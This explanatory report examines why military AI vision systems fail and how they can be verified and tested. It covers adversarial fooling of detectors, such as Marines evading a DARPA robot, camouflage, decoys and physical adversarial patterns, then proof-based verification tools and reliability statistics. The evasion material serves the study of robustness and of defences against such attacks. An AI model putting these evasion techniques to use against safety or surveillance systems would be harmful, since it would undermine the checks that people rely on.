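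Some military AI errors are plain inaccuracy rather than brittleness. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI produced hallucinations (made-up output) in Air Force targeting tests. These errors would count as brittleness only if the same software did well on more familiar tasks. In *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, Cropsey, an Air Force programme leader, favours narrow uses in which staff have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can check it.

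Older automation that does not learn from examples can also misclassify cases its designers handled badly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts the British inquiry's findings, which included the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the Tornado's failure to broadcast as it should have.

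### The legend of the tank detector

Writers on AI often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network classified held-out pictures perfectly but failed in the field. The photographers had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Nobody has found the experiment behind the tank story. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected many versions of the story in his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on whose tanks they were and on whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or something else. The earliest printed version he found dates from 1992. He thinks the story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research on recognising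 tanks in photographs. In his account, Fredkin asked whether the system might be picking up a difference of this kind, and people later retold his suspicion as a result.

The story may still be based on a classified experiment, but no one should cite the story as evidence. Models do learn shortcuts of this kind, as published results on the Waterbirds dataset show.

### An opponent who adapts

In the best-known case of people fooling a military detector, Marines used a cardboard box. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about AI and military power, citing Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Department's advanced research agency. For six days, engineers improved a robot's ability to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

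In a DARPA test, eight US Marines tried to approach an AI detection system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the system on people walking, and it failed to detect people who moved or looked different.

The result is informative even though only eight Marines took part. If the robot had had an even chance of detecting each one, all eight would have got through only once in 256 attempts, or somewhat more often because some of them moved in pairs. The Marines needed no knowledge of machine learning, and a human sentry would presumably have noticed people giggling under a box. There is no published score for how well the robot detected walking Marines, so the only evidence for the first half of the definition is the six days of training. The account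 is also an anecdote told to an author some time later, but it is still the clearest public example of brittleness under opposition.

An opponent changes what a test score means. Let r_c be the share of vehicles that a detector finds in condition c, and p_c the share of vehicles in that condition. Then

overall detection rate = Σ_c p_c r_c

Weather changes how common each condition is, regardless of how well the detector works in it. An enemy who learns where the detection rate is low can move his vehicles into that condition. Suppose a desert detector finds 97% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of those under camouflage nets, and that nets cover a tenth of the vehicles in the test. It finds 91% overall. If the enemy then covers every vehicle, it finds 40%. The test was accurate and the detector is unchanged, but the 91% no longer predicts how many vehicles it will find.

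Decoys cause false alarms. If the enemy parks 100 convincing dummies among 100 real vehicles, and the detector flags 97 of the real vehicles and 90 of the dummies, only about 52% of its alarms are correct. Testing the detector on a dataset without dummies would not have revealed this problem.

Camouflage already limits automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works better in large offensives, where forces have less cover. He gave no figures for uncovered targets, and camouflage also fools people, so his remark is stronger evidence of how much an opponent matters than of brittleness. The article presents Maven's 60% as support for his claim, but that figure comes from a different system and different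 conditions.

Adapting to a detector burdens the enemy too. Nets take time to put up, and soldiers who somersault towards a position arrive slowly and tired. The enemy also cannot see the detector's output, so he learns mostly from which vehicles get hit, and a vehicle may survive for reasons unrelated to the detector. An imperfect model can therefore still be worth having if it forces an opponent into slow and awkward behaviour, although a commander cannot judge from its old test score how well it now performs.

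### Altered surfaces

Digital adversarial examples change individual pixels in an image. An attacker who wants the same effect on a real vehicle can change only its surface, which the camera sees from different distances and angles and in different light.

Early results suggested that changes in viewing distance and angle would usually stop altered objects from fooling a model. In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from a range of distances and angles, and detectors still recognised most of them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then designed alterations that allowed for such variation, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their altered stop sign fooled a classifier in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was easier to fool than a military detector, because it only had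 to name a sign, not find one in a wide scene.

Less controlled tests have had mixed results. For a collection called *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues took more than 1,000 photographs in public places of printed patterns designed to fool detection models. They found that the effect was hard to maintain as distance, lighting and viewing angle varied, but that the patterns sometimes fooled models other than the ones they were designed for. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues tested a case closer to military use. Patterns on or near parked cars made a detector much worse at finding the cars from above, though light, weather and distance all affected the results.

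How much this matters depends on how a military uses its detector. A drone that circles a vehicle gets many views of it, whereas a satellite may get only one. If one clear detection is enough to alert an analyst, the pattern has to work in nearly all of the drone's views. An ordinary camouflage net is cheaper and also works against human eyes, so an army may have little reason to use patterns that target a specific model.

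DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, aimed to develop a theory of when models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and better ways of testing them. Its public products include APRICOT and Armory, a software platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions. These are useful because weak attacks make defences look better than they are (discussed in the section on measurement). GARD's public products do not include an estimate of how easily an enemy could fool any fielded American system.

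SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses that question more directly. DARPA plans to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air systems as an enemy would and measures the effect in realistic exercises. No SABER scores appear to be public, and a military that obtained them would have good reason to keep them secret.

### How good is the public record?

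Apart from the 2017 trial, almost every figure above comes from the reporting of one journalist, Manson. She wrote the 2024 Bloomberg article and the 2026 book, gave both interviews, and is the subject of both reviews. Air Force Times also took its Maven scores from her Bloomberg article. She interviewed hundreds of people, but Kraus wonders whether she sometimes got a curated view. Outsiders can do little to check her reporting, because Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and its budget is classified.

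Details also change when these stories are retold. Air Force Times reports that Simpson's program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test with a second sensor. People chose to make these cases public, often as a warning or to promote a product, so the cases cannot show how common brittleness is.

The figures usually come without the number of pictures tested, the rule for counting an answer as right, or the number of false alarms. If Maven's 30% in snow came from 50 pictures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, given sampling error alone. With 1,000 pictures, the range would be about 27% to 33%.

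## Can a learned model be verified by proof?

A test shows only how a model behaves on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that testing gives a lower bound on the number of failures, since finding n inputs that fail shows that there are at least n. Someone responsible for safety wants an upper bound. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle it is possible to prove properties of it, but those properties must first be stated precisely.

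### Finding something to prove

The army's real requirement is that the detector should recognise military vehicles. It cannot write this as a condition on pixel values, because anyone who could would already have a working detector. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, note that engineers specify a learned model only indirectly, by choosing its training data and training objective. Neither the data nor the objective determines the right answer for a new picture.

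Engineers can write down narrower requirements. The most common one is local robustness:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i

Here x is a particular picture, i indexes its pixel values, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The rule requires only that the model's answer stay the same, so it can be written without defining what a tank is. Someone testing for adversarial examples searches for an x′ that breaks the rule and may miss one that exists, whereas a proof shows that there are none.

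A second kind of requirement suits models whose inputs are physical quantities, such as speeds and distances. It sets a range for each input and a range the output must stay within whenever all the inputs are in theirs.

Both kinds require engineers to specify which inputs they mean. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) ask the same of any claim of robustness.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

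The best-known proofs concern a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Useful properties of such a network are easy to state. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict".

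*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove or refute such properties for networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from the ReLUs, such a network consists of linear equations, which standard methods solve easily. But each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations, far too many to check one by one.

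Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the two to match. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, then finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, or shows that there are none. Reluplex picks a ReLU whose values don't match, such as an input of 2 with an output of 5, and corrects them, which may create mismatches in other ReLUs. If repeated corrections don't resolve the mismatches, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. The search ends when all the ReLUs match, which means Reluplex has found a real violation, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), ReLUs cause most of the difficulty, and this approach often lets Reluplex disregard many of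 them.

Of the ten properties Katz and colleagues wrote, researchers now usually check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools, states that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems.

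This speed has no guarantee behind it. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a great many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses all true, and a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the value of this clause is

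1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. A network can add up such values for all the clauses. A second output can add a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, so it exposes any input that is not a plain true or false. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input brings the first output up to the number of clauses and keeps the second at zero. Anyone who could always answer that question quickly about networks could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

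### Bounds worked by hand

Most current tools start with something cheaper than an exact search. They work out a range that must contain the output. Take a tiny network with two inputs,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁)

and suppose that a positive y means "vehicle". At the point (1, 0.2), y is 0.8. To find out whether y stays positive when each input can move by up to ε, a tool carries the range of each quantity forward through the network.

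| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| x₂ − 0.5x₁ | −0.45 to −0.15 | −1.05 to 0.45 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.45 to 1.8 |

For ε = 0.1, the second ReLU is always off and y is at least 0.6, which proves that the answer is "vehicle" for every point in the square. For ε = 0.5, the computed range of y includes negative values. This does not show that y is ever negative, but y is −0.45 at (0.5, 0.7), which is a real counterexample. The proof works for any ε up to about 0.31.

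In this network the ranges happen to be exact, because the same corner of the square makes the first ReLU smallest and the second largest. Usually they are too wide. Suppose the second ReLU has the opposite sign inside it:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂)

For ε = 0.5, the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 1.8 and the second from 0 to 1.05, so the interval method gives y a lower bound of −1.05. But y is never negative here, because x₁ is positive, which makes the first ReLU at least as large as the second. The bound is too low because the method allows x₁ to be small in one ReLU and large in the other at the same time.

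A better method bounds each ReLU above or below with a straight line, which preserves its dependence on the inputs. In this square, the first ReLU is at least 0.7(x₁ − x₂), and the second is at most 0.7(0.5x₁ − x₂) + 0.315. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives y ≥ 0.35x₁ − 0.315, which is at least −0.14. This bound is much tighter but still doesn't prove the property.

Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. If the second ReLU is off, y equals the first ReLU, which cannot be negative. If the second is on, the first must be on too, and y simplifies to 0.5x₁, which is at least 0.25. Both cases are safe, so the property holds. This example needed only one split, but an image network may have many thousands of ReLUs and each further split can double the number of cases, which is why tools run out of time.

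### Randomised smoothing

Another approach avoids analysing the network at all. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a picture x, g adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy of x. If p_A is above one half, g gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

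R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

This is because a small change to the picture shifts all its noisy copies equally. The distributions of copies before and after the change mostly overlap, so the probability of each answer from f cannot change much. If the change has size d, the probability of the winning answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

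With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In practice, p_A has to be estimated from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and it takes hundreds of runs of the detector for a single picture.

A radius of 0.58 is small. An attacker who spread the change evenly over the 150,000 values of a 224-by-224 photograph could move each by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise R only to about 0.95. More noise would raise it further, but f would then have to recognise vehicles in much noisier pictures.

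### What the tools can prove in 2026

The yearly contest gives a fair picture of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams in 2025, and the 2026 contest had 11 teams with 13 tools. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with between about a hundred and 138 million parameters each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases, only 59% of all problems, and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

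These percentages would not carry over to a new network, because the people who proposed the problems chose ones that would make an interesting test of the tools, and in some sets they removed the easy ones. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. It proved 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, although each had fewer than 80,000 parameters and no pixel value could change by more than 1/255 of its range. On 45 problems with traffic-sign networks, the best of which classified 96% of German signs correctly, no tool produced a proof, and the winner found counterexamples for 36.

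The problem closest to the army's detector used a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The task was to prove that at least one of the boxes the model draws would still identify the object after any permitted change to the picture. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Developers can train image networks to be easier to verify by proof, but the networks lose accuracy. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for three networks that represent the state of the art in such training. The third column is the share of 10,000 test pictures that the network got right and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change would alter the answer. The last column is the share that α,β-CROWN had not settled after 1,000 seconds.

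| Pictures and ε | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

By comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues used as their baseline classified 95.3% of images correctly. An army that wanted proofs at 8/255 would have to accept a model that misclassifies more than 40% of clean images.

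Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug, NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one. These counts include both false proofs and claimed counterexamples that failed a check. False proofs are more dangerous and harder to catch. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the winner for 123. ACT may have been better, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the vision transformer problems may not expose faulty tools, because their designers had removed most of those with counterexamples.

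Organisers can catch some errors by using problems whose answers they already know. One set in the contest consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, as in the 3-SAT proof. In the long term, they want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Checkable proofs would be particularly useful for tools like this.

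Many verification tools reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a network's real output can differ slightly from the one in the proof. In earlier contests, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed most of this conflict, but the results in some borderline cases still depend on which software runs the network.

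### Why small neighbourhoods leave out the snow

Suppose the army proves local robustness at 8/255 around each of its 2,000 held-out desert pictures. None of these proofs would cover a snowy picture. If sand has a brightness of about 160 on the scale of 0 to 255 and snow about 240, the ground differs by 80 steps, ten times the permitted change. The proofs also wouldn't cover pictures of a new type of vehicle or pictures from an infrared camera.

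A larger ε would not solve this. Mid-grey is within 128 steps of every possible brightness, so a plain grey picture is within 128 steps of every photograph. A detector that kept its answer over that distance would have to give every photograph the same answer as the grey picture. Even when ε is well below 128, the permitted changes can blend a vehicle into the ground, and the detector ought to change its answer.

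Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the pictures around which a model's answer should stay constant, or specify the full region around each picture where it should. Researchers use small neighbourhoods because people can agree on those, but the region in which a tank remains a tank is larger and irregular in shape.

A locally robust model can also be right for the wrong reason. A detector that relies on churned sand could pass all 2,000 proofs, because a change of eight steps doesn't hide the churning. It would still fail when snow covered the ground. Such a proof is good evidence that a model resists faint adversarial alterations, but very little evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts.

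The ACAS Xu proofs are much more informative. The system has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so a property can cover a large part of the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. This suggests that proof suits small models that work on a few measured quantities, such as controllers and engine-wear monitors. Kroll and Berzins accept that the ACAS Xu result captures a real problem well. They are more cautious about interval bounds and similar ways of making models robust to small changes, and advise more research in military settings before these methods enter safety guidance. Verification tools are much faster than they were in 2017, but this does not improve the specifications for images.

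### Specifications over scenes

Researchers have tried to write specifications about changes in the scene instead of changes in the pixels. Some changes follow a formula. If R(x, θ) is the picture x rotated by an angle θ, one can ask for a proof that

f(R(x, θ)) = f(x) for every θ between −5° and 5°

A five-degree rotation may change most pixels by a large amount, but it depends on a single number, so the tool has far fewer possibilities to cover. Uniform changes in lighting are similar.

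Results for moving cameras are still modest. One set of 100 problems in the 2026 contest concerns networks that recognise objects indoors while the camera shifts or turns. The winner proved 93 of them, but the shifts are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves a centimetre, a thousand times as far, during a one-millisecond exposure.

A second network can learn to generate image changes that no formula describes, such as turning sand into snow. Engineers connect this generator to the classifier and prove a property of the two together. In one set of contest problems, the generator slants handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 problems, proving the property in 64. In another set, the generator produces the view from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and a controller steers using that image. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position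 and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 of these problems, and the property held in 59.

These proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. If its snow never has tyre tracks or glare, the proofs don't cover them. Someone must check the generator against real snow, which is the same task as validating a simulation. The approach is still an advance on proofs about small pixel changes, because engineers can at least argue about whether the generated scenes are the right ones.

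### Proofs about the whole system

Engineers can also assume a limit on the vision model's errors and prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the errors stay within that limit. They may then not need to prove anything about the model itself.

Suppose an unmanned truck drives at 10 metres per second, and a neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera pictures taken ten times a second. The truck brakes as soon as an estimate is 20 metres or less. Assume the estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres. Then the truck brakes, at the latest, on the first picture taken with the obstacle 15 metres away or less. It moves 1 metre between pictures, so the obstacle is still at least 14 metres away. With brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the truck needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, and it has at least 4 metres to spare.

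The contest includes harder proofs of this kind. The winner settled all 80 problems about whether a small drone with a learned controller would return to stable flight, proving the property in 68 of them. In these problems a small network also modelled the drone's physics, so the proofs depend on how well that network matches a real drone.

The truck's proof holds in any weather in which its assumption holds. In snow, the network may miss a white boulder, making its error far larger than the assumed 5 metres, and the truck may hit the boulder. The vision model is still brittle, but the proof replaces a vague requirement for reliable vision with a definite one, because the same arithmetic shows that the truck can tolerate errors of up to 9 metres. A safety monitor might catch some larger errors as they happen, but the army has to test the truck in snow to find out how often they occur there.

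## How much testing would validate a model for the field?

A test can estimate how often the unmanned truck's vision model makes errors of more than 9 metres. If the test conditions match the conditions of use, a short calculation shows how long the test should be. Most of the difficulty with learned models arises when the conditions don't match.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose testers draw scenes at random from exactly the conditions in which the truck will drive, and count a failure whenever the error exceeds 9 metres. If the model fails in a share p of such scenes, and the scenes are independent, the chance that n scenes pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence want a model that bad to get through at most 5% of the time. With C for the confidence, they need

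(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Scenes at 95% confidence | Scenes at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p scenes without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100, that is 299 scenes, but testers who want to allow one failure must plan for 473.

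The test protects the buyer from a bad model, but it often rejects a good one. A model that fails in 0.5% of scenes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 scenes without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800 scenes.

The army's desert detector would almost certainly fail such a test. It gets 4% of pictures wrong, so it has a 98% chance of at least one error in its first hundred. Failure-free testing suits components or whole systems that are already very reliable.

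### What safety standards would require

Many industries sort a system's functions into levels, each with a rough limit on how often a function may fail. Lohn lists approximate limits for several standards, including DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. The table gives his limits for aviation, the error rate each one implies for a model that handles ten images a second, and how long the model must run without failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

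| Level | Failures per hour | Errors per image | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36 million | 3,000 hours |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 34 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 360 billion | 3,400 years |
| A | 1 in a billion | 1 in 36 trillion | 340,000 years |

The accuracy of 0.99999997 that Lohn compares with that of image classifiers comes from the first row. His examples for levels A and B include missile launch, and those for levels C and D include weapons targeting.

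Even the test in the first row would involve 108 million images. Consecutive images from one camera are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials, and testers would do better to count hours or vehicles. Each image also needs a correct label. At five seconds per image, labelling them all would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for 75 people.

In 1993, long before neural networks became common, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the most demanding levels of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

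Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of a real program, which had fallen as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Their results are much less discouraging for software that runs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Testers can speed up the testing of a learned model in this way by using stored pictures, provided the pictures are already labelled.

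The requirement also depends on how often a system is used. For systems people use only occasionally, Lohn gives limits per use instead of per hour, and the lowest level allows between one failure in a hundred uses and one in ten. A detector with a 4% error rate would fall within that range if an analyst consulted it once a day, but not if it scanned video continuously.

### Is the comparison fair?

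Lohn raises one objection to his own comparison, that a system can be safer than its parts. Car makers may build a function of the highest safety level from two independent components of a lower level. They may also let a driver intervene, or restrict the vehicle to dry and sunny places.

The calculation for redundant parts depends heavily on independence. Suppose three detectors vote, and each gets a share p of the pictures wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in a share

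3p² − 2p³

of pictures. With p = 4% in the desert, voting cuts the errors to about 0.5%. With p = 39% in the snow, it cuts them only to 34%.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a later analysis of the same data, in which voting among three versions still reduced failures by a factor of five to nine.

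Detectors trained on the same desert pictures have more in common than those programs did, since they can all learn the same shortcut. A second sensor of a different type, such as radar, is a better choice than a second network because its errors in snow have different causes.

People make mistakes too, and Lohn notes that critical systems have evolved over a century to tolerate them. Authorities license pilots after exams and supervised hours, then keep checking that they are fit to fly. This is a fair argument against requiring a detector that advises an analyst to make only one error in 36 million images. However, every copy of a detector has the same weaknesses, so a fleet of drones can fail together on the first day of snow. An unusual situation is unlikely to defeat every pilot at once because people differ.

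The most serious objection is that aviation does not use DO-178C's levels as measured failure rates. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for airliners excludes software faults. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood was already asking how Airbus had gone from having such a requirement to claiming it had been met. Strigini also observes that scheduled air travel is nonetheless remarkably safe.

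Part of the explanation may be that conventional software can be free of faults. Let q be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a failure, and p its failure rate per use if it does have one. The chance that it survives n uses is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of survival never drops below q, however large n becomes. Careful design and review can make q high without any estimate of p, so a long safe record is possible even if testing could not have demonstrated it beforehand. A detector with a 4% error rate certainly has faults, so q is zero and its chance of survival falls towards zero as n grows.

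Conventional software is also assured through checks that do not carry over to neural networks. For the most critical aviation software, testers must show that their tests have exercised the code's decisions and the conditions within them. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that this criterion does not fit neural networks, where the input is what matters. A network runs almost the same code for a tank as for a tractor, so tests can exercise all of it without showing how the network performs in snow. Lohn's figures are too strict a requirement for most detectors, but testers largely cannot use aviation's alternative to measuring failure rates for them.

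### When the field differs from the test

All these calculations treat p as constant. Butler and Finelli remark in a footnote that the analysis becomes even harder if it is not.

Daniels and Tudor give an example from ordinary software. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The formula would then put its failure rate at no more than about 1 in 11,700 hours, with 95% confidence, yet the program would fail the next day. They argue that such statistics apply only to the exact version that passed, and only if the mix of conditions in use is identical to that in the test.

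Some of their objections matter less for a detector. Much ordinary software stores information from earlier inputs, so its 65,536th run can fail even though the first 65,535 succeeded, whereas a network that classifies single pictures processes each one independently. The objection about versions matters more, because Maven's contractors sometimes retrained its models overnight, and each retrained model would have to start its failure-free test again.

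As in the camouflage net example, the overall figure is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A model that identifies vehicle types might have an error rate of 5% in the desert and 70% in the snow.

| Share of use in snow | Field error |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 5% | 8.25% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| All | 70% |

If testers draw 2,000 pictures from a mix with 5% snow, they will measure an error rate of about 8.25%, give or take 1.2 points. With 200,000 pictures, the margin falls to about 0.12 points. If half the unit's work is in snow, both tests underestimate the error rate by about 29 points, and the larger one only makes testers more confident in the wrong figure.

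Brown and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms. More pictures reduce the variance of an estimate, but only a more representative range of conditions reduces its bias. An independent test set, which US rules call for, keeps developers from tuning a model to the test, but its mix of conditions can also be unrepresentative.

A rare condition may not appear in a test at all. If one scene in a thousand contains snow, a test that requires 299 scenes without a failure has a 74% chance of including no snow. The truck's model could then pass even if it failed in every snowy scene. The result would still be correct for the original mix of scenes, where snow would add only 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, but it would no longer apply if the truck moved north, where snow is more common.

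### Testing each condition separately

Testers can avoid guessing the mix of field conditions by testing each condition separately, which statisticians call stratified testing. They report error rates of 5% for desert and 70% for snow, and a commander who knows where the unit is going supplies the share of each condition. If nobody knows the shares, the field error rate still cannot exceed the highest of the separate rates, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. This limit is especially useful when an enemy can choose the conditions.

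Testing this way first requires dividing the operating envelope into conditions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes an envelope as a set of permitted ranges for measurable parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude and airspeed. A learned component on that aircraft might be specified for take-off speeds up to Mach 0.4, although the aircraft may actually use it up to Mach 0.5. Tests that sample only the specified range would miss inputs that the component will receive in ordinary use.

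The number of conditions grows quickly. If the army distinguishes four kinds of ground and three values each for weather, time of day, altitude and camera angle, there are 324 combinations. To rule out a 1% failure rate in each at 95% confidence, testers need 299 pictures per combination, or 96,876 in all. With so many tests, some bad combinations could still pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all 324 at once, testers would need 874 pictures of each, or about 283,000 in all.

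It is also not obvious which conditions belong on the list. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) compares ways of choosing additional training pictures for a model that finds planes in aerial images. The options included only snowy pictures, only snow-free ones, or a mixture. All of them led to roughly the same performance on new pictures until the sample reached 250 images. A difference that is striking to people may therefore have little effect on a particular model's performance, at least while the model has few pictures to learn from. Testers may spend much of their budget on such a difference before they discover this.

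Even a good list of conditions leaves variation within each combination. Fresh snow at noon and dirty snow at noon would count as the same combination, and the detector might fail on only one of them. The limit on field error holds only if the test pictures for each combination are like those the unit will meet.

### Pairs of conditions

Software testers have long had more combinations than they can test. In ordinary software, interactions between only a few parameters cause most failures, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), so testers often make sure that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Twenty two-valued conditions have more than a million full combinations but only 760 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

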